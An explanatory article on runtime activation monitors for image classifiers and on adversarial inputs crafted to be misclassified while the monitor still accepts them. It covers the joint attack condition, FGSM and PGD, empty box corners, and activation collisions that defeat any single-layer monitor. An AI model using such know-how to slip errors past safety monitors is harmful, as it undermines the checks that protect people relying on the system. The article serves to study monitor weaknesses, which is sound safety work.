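# Adversarial inputs that activation monitors accept as familiar

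## Activation monitors and adversarial inputs

An activation monitor is a program that runs beside a trained neural network and checks whether the network's internal values on a new input resemble those it produced on its training data. The monitor lets the network's answer through if they do and raises a warning if they don't. Engineers want such monitors for perception systems in cars, trains and aircraft because the network's answers can only be checked indirectly during operation. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) point out in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that nothing on board can compare those answers with the truth.

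An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered slightly so that the network gets it wrong. If the network answers wrongly on the altered input while its internal values stay within the recorded values, the monitor does not flag the error.

### Layers, neurons and the activation vector

Most of the research concerns classifiers, networks that take an image as a list of pixel values and return one class from a fixed set, such as the ten digits. A feed-forward network passes its input in one direction through a sequence of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer has one neuron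 per class, and the network returns the class whose neuron has the highest value. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed.

Hidden layers are the layers between input and output. A hidden layer's activation vector is the list of values its neurons take on a given input, so a layer of 40 neurons has a vector of 40 numbers. A ReLU neuron is on when its value is positive and off when it is zero. Replacing each value with 1 for on or 0 for off gives the activation pattern, so (0.7, 0, 2.1) becomes 101.

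Monitors normally use a layer close to the output. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) justifies this choice with the explicit assumption that inputs produce similar values in those layers if they belong to the same class, and different values otherwise. Adversarial inputs may not satisfy this assumption.

### How a monitor records the training data

In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) build their monitor after training. They run the training images through the network again and, for each image it classifies correctly, add the activation pattern to a set for that class. They store each set as a binary decision diagram, a compact data structure for collections of bit strings. This makes lookups fast but can handle only about 200 neurons. For wider layers, they monitor only the neurons that most influence the class and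 let the rest take any value.

At runtime, the network classifies a new image and the monitor looks up the image's pattern in the set for the predicted class, since the true class is unknown. If the pattern is missing, the monitor flags the prediction. In the inventors' example, the network classifies a scooter as a car, but the scooter's pattern is not in the set for cars.

On/off patterns do not record magnitude, so values of 0.01 and 50 both count as on. Henzinger and colleagues instead record, for each class, the lowest and highest value each neuron took on the correctly classified training inputs. Together these intervals form a box, which needs only 2d numbers for d neurons, however large the training set. The method works with any activation function. When it monitors several layers, it accepts a prediction only if the activation vector at every one of them passes. In their experiments,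 a check took less than a millisecond per input, even with several layers monitored.

A single box per class often covers too much empty space. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021) illustrate this in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* with a toy network that has two monitored neurons. Four correctly classified training inputs of class 1 give the vectors (0.078, 0.062), (0.222, 0.162), (0.69, 0.61) and (0.79, 0.71). A single box around them runs from 0.078 to 0.79 on one neuron and from 0.062 to 0.71 on the other, and most of it is empty. The network also misclassifies two class 2 training inputs as class 1. Their vectors, (0.289, 0.281) and (0.389, 0.381), lie in the empty middle of the box, so the monitor would accept both errors.

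The remedy is to group nearby vectors into clusters and draw a box around each cluster. In the toy example, this gives one small box around the two low vectors and another around the two high ones, and both errors fall outside both boxes. Henzinger and colleagues form the clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into k groups around their averages, and increase k until another cluster brings too little improvement. At runtime, the monitor accepts a prediction if the activation vector lies in at least one box of the predicted class. For the prediction "class 1", it accepts a new input with the vector (0.14, 0.13) and flags one with (0.58, 0.56).

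The stored patterns or boxes make up the activation abstraction. The term comes from program analysis, where an abstraction replaces an exact collection of values with a simpler, larger set that contains it. The monitor never flags an input used to build the set, since the set contains everything recorded, but the set's larger size means the monitor also accepts activation vectors that no training input produced.

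### Loosening and tightening the monitor

A pattern monitor that accepts only exact matches flags far too many inputs. Cheng and colleagues built one for the stop sign in a benchmark of German traffic signs. It flagged about 33% of images, although the network's error rate was only 3.27%. Most of those flags were false alarms, meaning flags on ordinary inputs that the network had classified correctly.

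Pattern monitors measure slack by Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two patterns differ. If the record holds only 001 and the monitor allows a distance of one, it also accepts 101, 011 and 000. The accepted set grows quickly with pattern length. In a layer of 40 neurons, a monitor that allows a distance of two accepts 821 patterns for a single recorded one.

Cheng and colleagues measured the effect on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a network that misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. The last column of the table follows from their figures.

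| Allowed Hamming distance | Images flagged, per 10,000 | Flagged images that were errors | Share of all errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% |

As the distance grows, each warning becomes more credible, but the monitor catches fewer errors. The inventors emphasize credibility, so they raise the distance on a labelled validation set until an image that still falls outside the record is also likely to be misclassified. At a distance of two, the monitor gives no warning on 99.4% of images. Infrequent warnings are desirable in a moving car, but the monitor also accepts 100 of the 119 misclassified images. These are ordinary errors on unaltered digits, not the result of an attack.

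A tolerance loosens a box monitor by widening every interval at both ends. Henzinger and colleagues enlarged their boxes by 10% on the traffic-sign data, where each class had fewer than 1,000 training images and the tight boxes were too small. On MNIST, with five digits known to the network and five withheld, an enlargement factor of 0.09 was enough to remove all false alarms.

Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, developed a more principled margin after testing monitors on a laboratory race track, where tiny changes in lighting over the day could cause false alarms. Cheng considers even a 1% false alarm rate unacceptable for driving. For each training input, the method calculates a conservative bound on how much each monitored neuron's value could change if every input value changed by up to some amount Δ, then enlarges the box to contain those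 changes. The method can also apply the change at an intermediate layer. The false alarm rate fell from 0.62% to 0.125%, while detection of darkness, a construction site and ice on the track stayed roughly the same. Cheng also proves that the monitor never warns about an input whose values all lie within Δ of those of some training input.

Using more clusters per class has the opposite effect, since smaller boxes enclose less empty space. Wu and colleagues tested this by giving a digit classifier pictures of clothing as unfamiliar inputs. Their monitors raised few false alarms but missed many of the clothing pictures. The researchers attributed this to coarse boxes, and finer clustering reduced the misses considerably. But if clustering is so fine that every cluster has a single member, each box is a single point, and the monitor accepts only the activations recorded from its training set.

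The best number of clusters depends on the data. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) found that extra clusters improved detection on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and fewer images in each, extra clusters made detection slightly worse when the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones. Their version also replaces the yes-or-no verdict with scores. One score counts how many monitored values fall outside the best-fitting box of the predicted class, and the operator decides how many are too many.

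### What the inventors wanted monitors to do

Cheng and colleagues wanted their monitor to check whether a network's decision has support in its training data. A warning means that the training data contained nothing sufficiently similar, so the rest of the system should rely less on the decision. They also intended the warnings to help developers, since frequent warnings suggest that conditions have drifted from the training data and that the network needs an update.

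Henzinger and colleagues designed their monitor for novelty detection, which means recognizing inputs that belong to no class seen in training. A classifier has to return one of its classes even for an object of a kind it was never trained on, and the monitor lets the system output "do not know" instead. They tested this by training networks on some of the classes in a dataset and then showing them inputs from all the classes.

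Neither group set out to catch deliberately altered inputs. Cheng and colleagues mention filters for adversarial attacks only to distinguish their own method, which they say guarantees that any pattern the monitor reports as unseen is absent from the record. That guarantee does not cover the inputs the monitor accepts. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that although a vector outside the box certainly does not belong to the recorded set, a vector inside it may come from an input of another class. They suggest running a second novelty detector in parallel for such cases.

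*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) has since classified monitors in a way that separates unfamiliar inputs from wrong answers. It distinguishes monitors that check the operating conditions, monitors that look for departures from the training distribution, and monitors that try to predict the network's own failures. It places box monitors in the second group. The pattern monitor is in the third because its inventors judged it by the errors it caught. The separation matters because a network can fail even on data from its training distribution, as Dario and colleagues note from earlier work. It matters more now that engineers also use box monitors to support safety proofs and researchers have successfully attacked these monitors.

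### Adversarial inputs and the perturbation budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. The same change could also make a second network, trained on different data, misclassify the image, so the fault was not specific to one training run. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe the changes as small but intentionally worst-case, unlike noise, which is rarely worst-case. An adversarial input is therefore a correctly classified input that has been deliberately changed by a small amount so that the network misclassifies it.

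The perturbation budget limits how much an attack may change an input, and a norm is the rule for measuring that change. The L-infinity norm, or maximum norm, measures the largest change to any single input value. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.1 in this norm lets an attack change every pixel at once by up to 0.1. The L2 norm measures the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, so budgets in the two norms are not directly comparable.

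Goodfellow and colleagues justify the maximum norm by the limited precision of digital images. A picture stored with 8 bits per pixel discards any difference below 1/255 of the brightness range, and a classifier should not change its answer over differences that small. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues treat the budget more generally, as a set of allowed changes chosen so that the altered image looks similar to the original.

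Two attacks recur throughout the experiments. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, uses the network's gradient, which measures how each pixel affects the error. It changes all pixels in one step, each in the direction that increases the error. In the original tests on MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

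Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several such steps and brings the image back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside. Mądry and colleagues found PGD stronger than the single-step attack and conjectured that no other attack that uses only gradients would do much better.

In their basic form, both are fixed attacks, meaning they target only the classifier and ignore any monitor. An adversarial input they produce counts as accepted if the monitor fails to flag it. Cheng's Δ limits the change to each input value separately, as an L-infinity budget does, so an attacker who changes each pixel of a training image by at most Δ will never trigger Cheng's monitor, whatever class the network returns.

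## What it means for a wrong answer to stay inside the abstraction

To get a wrong answer past a monitored network, an attacker has to fool the classifier and the monitor with the same input. Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar (2021), in *Hack The Box*, state this as a joint condition: given an input x, find an x′ very close to it that receives a different prediction and that the monitor accepts. A perturbation budget ε makes "very close" exact. If the network classifies x correctly, then x′ is an accepted adversarial input when it meets three conditions:

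1. ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: the change stays within the budget, measured in the chosen norm.
2. predict(x′) ≠ predict(x): the network gives a different answer.
3. monitor(x′, predict(x′)) = accept: the activation vector of x′ lies in the abstraction of the class that the network now predicts.

The condition on predictions does not mention the true class, so a different answer is wrong only if the change to the input is too small to alter what the picture shows. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) makes this assumption explicit by allowing only changes that preserve an image's meaning, so that x and x′ share a label. With a budget large enough to turn a 3 into an 8, the network might be right to change its answer.

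*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a more general definition for any classifier that can also reject an input. Such a classifier is robust on x if it classifies x correctly and, for every x′ within ε, either returns the true label or rejects. It fails if it accepts an adversarial input or rejects the unaltered x. Tramèr requires it to accept x because otherwise a detector could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. For the same reason, a count of accepted adversarial inputs means little without the monitor's false alarm rate.

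The definition covers every x′ within the budget, whichever attack produces it. One example is enough to prove that an attacker can fool the monitor near x. A failed attack doesn't rule this out, because PGD may return an image that the monitor flags while another image within the same budget would pass.

Some monitors have more than two verdicts, so their designers must decide which ones count as acceptance. Wu and colleagues build boxes from a class's wrong predictions as well as its correct ones. Their monitor accepts a vector that lies only in the boxes for correct predictions, rejects one that lies outside those boxes, and returns "uncertain" for one that lies in both kinds of box. In their toy network, a second box around the two errors inside the class 1 box would change the verdict on both from "accept" to "uncertain". If the rest of the system treats "uncertain" as a warning, the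 monitor has not accepted an adversarial input that gets that verdict.

### Inside which class's abstraction?

"Inside the abstraction" can mean inside the abstraction of the class the network predicts, of the input's true class, or of any class. To see how these differ, suppose the monitored layer has two neurons with values u and v, and the network answers A when u is larger and B when v is larger. Two training images of class A give the vectors (0.5, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.6), and two of class B give (0.1, 0.4) and (0.55, 0.9). Box A then runs from 0.5 to 0.9 on u and from 0.1 to 0.6 on v. Box B runs from 0.1 to 0.55 on u and from 0.4 to 0.9 on v.

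An attacker now changes an image of class A so that the network answers B. The table shows four vectors the changed image might have.

| Activation vector | In box A (true class) | In box B (predicted class) | Verdict of a per-class monitor | In one box around all four training vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.30, 0.70) | no | yes | accept | yes |
| (0.57, 0.59) | yes | no | flag | yes |
| (0.52, 0.58) | yes | yes | accept | yes |
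| (0.20, 0.30) | no | no | flag | yes |

The per-class monitors of Cheng and colleagues and Henzinger and colleagues compare an input only with the abstraction of the class the network predicts. Henzinger and colleagues give an example with a network trained on two digits. In a two-dimensional view of the boxes, three images of an unfamiliar digit fall inside the box of one known class. Even if they lie inside that box in every dimension, the monitor rejects them whenever the network predicts the other class.

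A solver that checks a network before deployment can use the true class, since it starts from a known image x. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) use activation patterns in such a check to specify correct behavior formally. Their pattern for a class includes a neuron as on or off only if it is in that state for at least a share δ of the class's training images. The solver tries to prove that the network assigns x's class to every input that is within ε of x and follows that class's pattern. For one image of a 1, with ε = 0.05, the solver found a counterexample that follows the pattern for 1 but that the network classifies as 8.

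That counterexample resembles the vector (0.57, 0.59) in the table if it follows only the pattern for 1, and (0.52, 0.58) if it also follows the pattern for 8. A runtime monitor would check the pattern for 8, so the counterexample alone doesn't establish that the monitor would accept the error. Even a successful proof would rule out only the misclassified inputs near x that follow the pattern for 1. It wouldn't rule out inputs that follow the pattern for 8 instead, which resemble (0.30, 0.70), a vector outside box A but inside box B.

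Other detectors ignore the predicted class. The Mahalanobis detector, one of those Chen, Li and colleagues examined, measures how far an activation vector lies from the average of the closest class. Cheng goes further and pools the whole training set into a single record. The network in Cheng's race-track test produced waypoints for steering, so it had no classes to separate. When there are classes, the pooled record also covers space between them. In the table, (0.20, 0.30) lies in neither class's box, but a single box around all the training vectors contains it.

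When the abstractions of the true and predicted classes overlap, an input in the overlap, such as (0.52, 0.58), is inside both. The monitor accepts it, and the wrong answer also violates the true class's specification. Such overlaps occur in real networks. With their loosest patterns, Geng and colleagues could construct, for any two digits, inputs that follow the patterns of both.

### Four cases that resemble it

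Each case below shares some features with an accepted adversarial input but is a different kind of event.

| Case | Input before any change | Network's final answer | Monitor's final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted adversarial input | correctly classified | wrong | accept |
| Ordinary accepted error | no change takes place | wrong | accept |
| Flagged adversarial input | correctly classified | wrong | flag |
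| Unseen-class input pulled into a box | unknown class, flagged | wrong | accept |
| Valid input pushed out of its box | correctly classified, accepted | right | flag |

A monitor can accept wrong answers on ordinary inputs without any attacker, as the MNIST pattern monitor did. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) call mistakes on inputs that resemble the training data in-distribution errors. They simulated a perfect novelty detector, which flags every image from an unseen class and accepts every test image from the known classes. In at least half of the 18 combinations of data and network they tried, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, and all the missed errors were on ordinary test images.

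Researchers measure ordinary errors as a rate over a test set, but an attack on an input x succeeds if the monitor accepts even one adversarial input within the perturbation budget around x. A monitor can therefore catch most ordinary errors and still be easy to fool, because an attacker searches for the errors it accepts.

An unaltered image can also lie in the wrong class's abstraction without causing an error. Geng and colleagues found 20 MNIST test images of other digits that follow their loosest pattern for 0. If the network correctly classifies one of these as a 6, a per-class monitor checks it only against the pattern for 6, so the match with 0 has no effect.

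When the monitor flags an adversarial input, Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar count the attack as a failure because the system discards the wrong answer. But the network has still made a mistake, and the system must proceed without an answer. The attacker can also start another search from the flagged image.

In the last two cases, Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar formulate the attacks to change the monitor's verdict while keeping the network's prediction the same. Pulling an input from an unseen class into a box could let an intruder pass a face recognition system as an authorized user. The network's answer was already wrong, since the correct class was not among its options. Pushing a valid input out of a box could lock out a legitimate user whose face the network recognizes correctly.

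Chen, Li and colleagues use driving examples to illustrate what they call outlier and inlier attacks. In an outlier attack, a slightly altered mailbox passes the detector and the classifier labels it a stop sign. In an inlier attack, the detector rejects a slightly altered stop sign, so the car may fail to stop. Neither example meets the definition of an accepted adversarial input, because the mailbox was never a correctly classified input and the stop sign does not pass the detector.

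### Should a novelty monitor flag an adversarial input?

Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar leave open whether a novelty monitor should flag adversarial inputs. They note that it isn't meant to detect them and might reasonably accept them, since they are so close to the originals. But flagging them would defeat the attack. The earlier *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations* (2018) reported good results at detecting adversarial inputs but called it unclear whether they count as outside the training distribution.

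Chen, Li and colleagues argue that a novelty detector should accept an altered image if the change preserves its meaning, because the image is still in the distribution it came from. To support this, they tested nine detectors on images altered by PGD with a budget of 1/255. They set each detector to flag 5% of ordinary test images. The detectors flagged between 4% and 13% of the altered images on CIFAR-10, and between 0.06% and 8% on CIFAR-100. The Mahalanobis detector, which uses hidden activations, flagged about 7% on CIFAR-10 and about 4% on CIFAR-100.

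These results show that the detectors treated most altered images as familiar. They don't show whether the detectors should have, because poor detectors could equally have produced the same low rates. The budget was also very small.

Some statistical evidence suggests the opposite. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that adversarial inputs, taken together, have a different distribution from ordinary data. But it also describes each one as an ordinary image with a minimal change. Two large groups of images can differ in distribution even if every altered image is very close to its original, so both sides can cite this finding.

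Guérin and colleagues start instead from the purpose of a monitor, which in their view is to stop wrong predictions before they spread through the system. Their ideal monitor flags an input exactly when the network's answer differs from the truth, however familiar the input looks. It should therefore flag every adversarial input but accept an altered image that the network still classifies correctly. When they simulated a detector that flagged every altered image, it raised many warnings about correct answers and still missed the errors on unaltered images.

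They also tested real box monitors by this standard, using one box per class built from correctly classified training data. Averaged over 54 combinations of data and network, a third of which involved adversarial inputs, the monitors caught 77% of the network's errors, and 68% of their warnings were justified.

Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) also put reliability first in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*. They argue that one score should cover ordinary errors, unfamiliar inputs and adversarial inputs, because all three undermine reliability. Their method clusters activations at several layers and uses the clusters to estimate, at each layer, how likely each class is. It then compares these estimates with the typical ones for the predicted class and lowers the score if they match poorly.

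However, flagging an input can cause problems. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) give the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign. The car may be unable to choose a response, and a person may have to step in. The researchers tested an existing defense, CCAT, on MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.4 and found that it rejected only 1.82% of unaltered images. But 99.3% of the test images could be altered by 0.02 or less in a way that made CCAT reject them.

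They would prefer the classifier to get slightly altered inputs right, so they penalize rejection more when the change is small. One of their penalty functions is (1 − r/ε)^t, where r is the size of the change, ε is the largest change allowed, and t controls how quickly the penalty falls as r grows. With t = 1, the penalty for rejecting an unaltered image is 1, the same as for a wrong answer. It falls to 0.5 when the change is half of ε and to 0 when the change equals ε.

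An activation monitor cannot correct the network. Once the network has misclassified an altered image, the monitor can only accept the error or flag it, and this cost function penalizes flagging less than accepting. It counts against flagging only when the network still classifies the image correctly.

The argument for accepting the image also depends on which class it is compared with. Suppose an attacker alters a 1 so that the network classifies it as an 8. The image is still familiar as a 1, so a detector that compares it with every class would accept it. A per-class monitor checks whether the training images of 8 support the answer "8", and a faintly altered 1 doesn't look like those images. A warning would be correct even if familiarity were the only concern, and it would serve the purpose of Cheng and colleagues' monitor.

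Henzinger and colleagues are less consistent on this point. They treat detecting errors on known classes as a separate task, so accepting the altered 1 would not count as a failure of the monitor. But they score every wrong prediction inside the abstraction as a miss. They count only correct predictions outside the abstraction as false alarms, so flagging an adversarial input is never a false alarm.

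Whether a monitor should accept an adversarial input therefore depends on what the monitor is for. Developers who use warnings to discover new kinds of objects learn nothing from a warning about an altered image of a 1, so for them, accepting that image is not a failure. Cheng's pooled monitor accepts small changes to training images by design. But if a vehicle acts on every answer the monitor accepts, the monitor must flag wrong answers whatever their cause, and it misses an error each time it accepts an adversarial input.

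## Why familiar activations can come with a wrong answer

An activation monitor can accept a wrong answer when its abstraction is loose enough to include activation vectors that no training input produced, and an altered input produces one of them. It can also do so when the network gives two inputs of different classes the same activation vector. A finer abstraction can fix the first problem, but no monitor of a layer can distinguish two inputs that are identical at that layer. Both problems come from how a ReLU network divides up its inputs.

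### Fixed neuron states make the network affine

A ReLU neuron either passes on its weighted sum or outputs zero, so when the state of every neuron is fixed, each output is an affine function of the input (a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant). Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, compute the weights of that sum by deleting the rows and columns for inactive neurons from the weight matrices and multiplying the matrices that remain.

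*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example of a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. The first hidden layer computes a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). The second computes c = ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b) and d = ReLU(−0.5a + 0.1b). The score for class 1 is c − d, and the score for class 2 is d − c. Suppose a is on and b is off, so x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. Then c = 0.5(x₁ − x₂) and d = 0, so the score for class 1 is positive, the score for class 2 is negative, and the network assigns class 1 to every such input.

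Each neuron's state adds one linear inequality, so the inputs that share a complete pattern form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides and no dents. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) proves this for networks of any depth. Inside such a region, the boundary between two predicted classes is flat because the two classes' affine scores are equal there. The boundary can cross the region, so two inputs with the same complete pattern can get different answers.

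Finding an accepted adversarial input inside one region is a linear feasibility problem: does any input satisfy a given list of linear inequalities? Take a digit classifier with 784 pixels, ten classes and four hidden layers of 256 neurons, and ask whether it can mistake a particular 1 for an 8:

- A budget in the maximum norm gives two inequalities per pixel, 1,568 in all.
- The region gives one inequality per hidden neuron, 1,024 in all.
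- The prediction "8" gives nine inequalities, one for each class whose score must be lower.
- A box monitor adds two inequalities per monitored neuron. A pattern monitor adds none, since the region already fixes every neuron's state.

Standard linear programming can solve such a problem for one region. The monitor adds more inequalities of the same form, which shrink the set of possible solutions but don't necessarily rule out every wrong answer.

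The full search is hard because there are so many regions. A network with n hidden neurons has 2ⁿ conceivable patterns. *Finding Input Characterizations for Output Properties in ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) notes that many contain no input because their inequalities contradict each other. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) adds that many others occur only far outside a system's operating range. Neighboring regions differ in the state of one neuron, so a small change to an image may cross several borders, and a solver must cover every region within the budget to prove that there are no errors.

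### A one-layer monitor accepts many regions at once

A monitor that recorded the state of every neuron would be very strict because, as Gopinath and colleagues point out, a complete pattern may fit only the input that produced it and a few nearly identical ones. Monitors usually read a single layer instead and do not check any neurons in earlier layers.

In the example above, suppose a monitor reads only c and d and accepts "c on, d off". It accepts inputs in the wedge where a is on and b is off, but also inputs for which a and b are both on and a is greater than 0.4b. The score for class 1 is 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ in the wedge and 0.3x₁ − 0.7x₂ in the second region. The monitor treats the two regions as one, although the network computes a different function on each. In general, a monitor that checks the pattern of one layer accepts every region whose earlier neurons are compatible with that pattern.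 If the layer is too close to the output, this may include every region that leads to the same answer, and the monitor would then accept whatever the network predicts.

Leaving neurons unspecified also merges regions. Geng and colleagues trained a network with six hidden neurons on 20 points in a plane. Of the ten points in one class, eight produced one complete activation pattern and two produced another. The two patterns differed only in the second neuron, so a pattern that leaves this neuron unspecified covers all ten points.

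A larger region doesn't necessarily contain errors. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied a network that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. One pattern covered 26% of the inputs for which the right advice was a weak left turn. Leaving more neurons unconstrained raised the coverage to 32%, and the network still gave the same advice throughout the region. Whether a union of regions contains a wrong answer depends on the network's weights, and the monitor's record of training activations isn't enough to determine this.

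### Empty corners of a box

A box records the range of each neuron separately but not which values occurred together. It therefore accepts a vector that combines one neuron's lowest value with another's highest, even if no training input produced that combination.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, study the corners of boxes for this reason. They call a corner supported if at least one training vector lies in it and unsupported otherwise. One of their examples has a box from 0 to 1 on one neuron and from 2 to 3 on another, built from five training vectors:

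(0.1, 2.9), (0.3, 2.6), (0.6, 2.3), (0.8, 2.8), (0.9, 2.1)

These run roughly from the top left to the bottom right, and the bottom-left corner is empty. An input that lands there passes the monitor, but nobody knows what the network will answer.

The number of corners doubles with each added neuron, so k boxes over d neurons have k·2ᵈ corners. One box over 40 neurons has about 1.1 trillion. Each training image's vector lies in at most one corner, so MNIST's 60,000 training images can support at most 60,000 corners. At least 99.99999% are therefore unsupported. Many may also be unreachable, because no image makes the network produce those values together. The researchers had trouble finding natural-looking images for the corners they selected. But when they fed vectors from these corners directly into the later layers, the network gave overconfident predictions.

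To fix this, they retrain only the layers after the monitored one, so that the network assigns low confidence to every class in unsupported corners but keeps its predictions on the training data. The monitor's boxes remain valid because the earlier layers don't change.

Clustering removes some of this empty space. To measure how much, Wu and colleagues divide the original box into equal cells and count those that the smaller boxes still touch. In an example with five vectors and 25 cells, two smaller boxes touch seven cells, or 28%. An altered input that lands in one of the other 18 cells now triggers a warning.

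### A network with two inputs

In the following example, a network gives a wrong answer inside a box, and the box's looseness is not the cause. The network has two inputs, u and v. The true class is A if u is below 0.5 and B otherwise, so v does not affect it. But the network computes s = u + 10v and has two hidden neurons, h₁ = ReLU(s) and h₂ = ReLU(1 − s). It predicts B if h₁ exceeds h₂, which happens exactly when s is above 0.5, and A otherwise.

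All six training inputs have v = 0:

| Training input (u, v) | True class | h₁ | h₂ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | A | 0.1 | 0.9 | A |
| (0.2, 0) | A | 0.2 | 0.8 | A |
| (0.3, 0) | A | 0.3 | 0.7 | A |
| (0.7, 0) | B | 0.7 | 0.3 | B |
| (0.8, 0) | B | 0.8 | 0.2 | B |
| (0.9, 0) | B | 0.9 | 0.1 | B |

The network classifies every training input correctly. The large weight on v causes no errors on these inputs because v is the same in all of them. Box A runs from 0.1 to 0.3 on h₁ and from 0.7 to 0.9 on h₂. Box B runs from 0.7 to 0.9 on h₁ and from 0.1 to 0.3 on h₂.

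An attacker changes (0.2, 0) to (0.25, 0.05). The true class is still A because u is still below 0.5. But s is now 0.25 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.75, which gives h = (0.75, 0.25). The network predicts B, and h lies inside box B. Since each value moved by 0.05, the altered input is an accepted adversarial input for a budget of 0.05 in the maximum norm.

The same result follows from the linear inequalities. With both neurons on, an accepted adversarial input near (0.2, 0) has to satisfy:

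- 0.15 ≤ u ≤ 0.25 and −0.05 ≤ v ≤ 0.05 (the budget)
- 0 < u + 10v < 1 (both neurons on)
- u + 10v > 0.5 (the prediction is B)
- 0.7 ≤ u + 10v ≤ 0.9 (the vector is in box B)

The budget allows s to reach 0.75, so the inequalities have solutions. With a budget of ε, s can reach at most 0.2 + 11ε, which passes 0.5 when ε is about 0.027 and reaches 0.7 when ε is about 0.045. For budgets between those two values, the network makes mistakes near (0.2, 0), but the box monitor flags all of them, so it does protect against the smallest successful changes to the input.

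Both neurons are on for all six training inputs, so an on/off pattern monitor records the same pattern for classes A and B. It accepts every prediction for which s lies between 0 and 1, including all the mistakes that the box monitor would flag.

Shrinking box B to the activations the network can reach would not exclude the altered input. Since h₁ + h₂ = 1 whenever both neurons are on, the network can reach only the box's diagonal from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.9, 0.1). Henzinger and colleagues also tried a tighter shape, the octagon, which adds diagonal limits for each pair of neurons. An octagon around the three class B vectors would cover exactly that diagonal, which includes the altered input's vector, (0.75, 0.25).

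### Identical activation vectors defeat every monitor of the layer

The input (0.75, 0) is an ordinary member of class B. Like the altered input (0.25, 0.05), it gives s = 0.75 and the activation vector h = (0.75, 0.25). Two different inputs with the same activation vector form a collision.

The argument holds for any network and any monitor that reads a single layer. The monitored layer maps an input x to an activation vector h(x), and the later layers calculate the prediction from h(x) alone. The monitor uses only h(x) and this prediction, so its verdict also depends only on h(x). If h(x′) = h(z), then x′ and z get the same prediction and the same verdict. If they belong to different classes and the network is right about z, it is wrong about x′. The monitor must then either accept both and miss the error on x′, or flag both and raise a false alarm on z.

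The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the abstraction, so using boxes, clusters or a more elaborate set instead of patterns makes no difference to the pair. The table applies three monitors to four inputs, all of which the network classifies as B. The exact-record monitor accepts only vectors identical to one from training.

| Input (u, v) | True class | h | Pattern monitor | Box monitor | Exact-record monitor |
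|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.24, 0.04) | A | (0.64, 0.36) | accept | flag | flag |
| (0.25, 0.05) | A | (0.75, 0.25) | accept | accept | flag |
| (0.75, 0) | B | (0.75, 0.25) | accept | accept | flag |
| (0.20, 0.05) | A | (0.70, 0.30) | accept | accept | accept |

The box monitor catches the error on (0.24, 0.04), so the pattern monitor missed it only because it was too loose. The exact record also catches the error on (0.25, 0.05), but it raises a false alarm on (0.75, 0). The exact record is the strictest possible monitor of this layer that never flags its own training data, yet it still accepts the wrong answer on (0.20, 0.05), because this input collides with the training input (0.7, 0). The misclassified input lies within 0.05 of a correctly classified one.

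Henzinger and colleagues assume that different classes produce different values near the output. Under that assumption, when a wrong prediction falls inside the abstraction, the monitor cannot have recorded a neighboring vector during training, so they conclude that the abstraction is too coarse. A collision between classes violates the assumption, so the conclusion no longer follows.

The monitor built by Wu and colleagues returns "uncertain" where boxes for correct and wrong predictions overlap. They say that many such verdicts may mean that the boxes are too coarse or that the network separates the classes poorly. On MNIST, smaller clusters reduced uncertain verdicts to zero in most cases, which suggests that coarse boxes had caused them, but the researchers warn that single-member clusters could produce the same result. Their test included no deliberately altered digits, so it doesn't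 establish how well the network separates those from ordinary ones.

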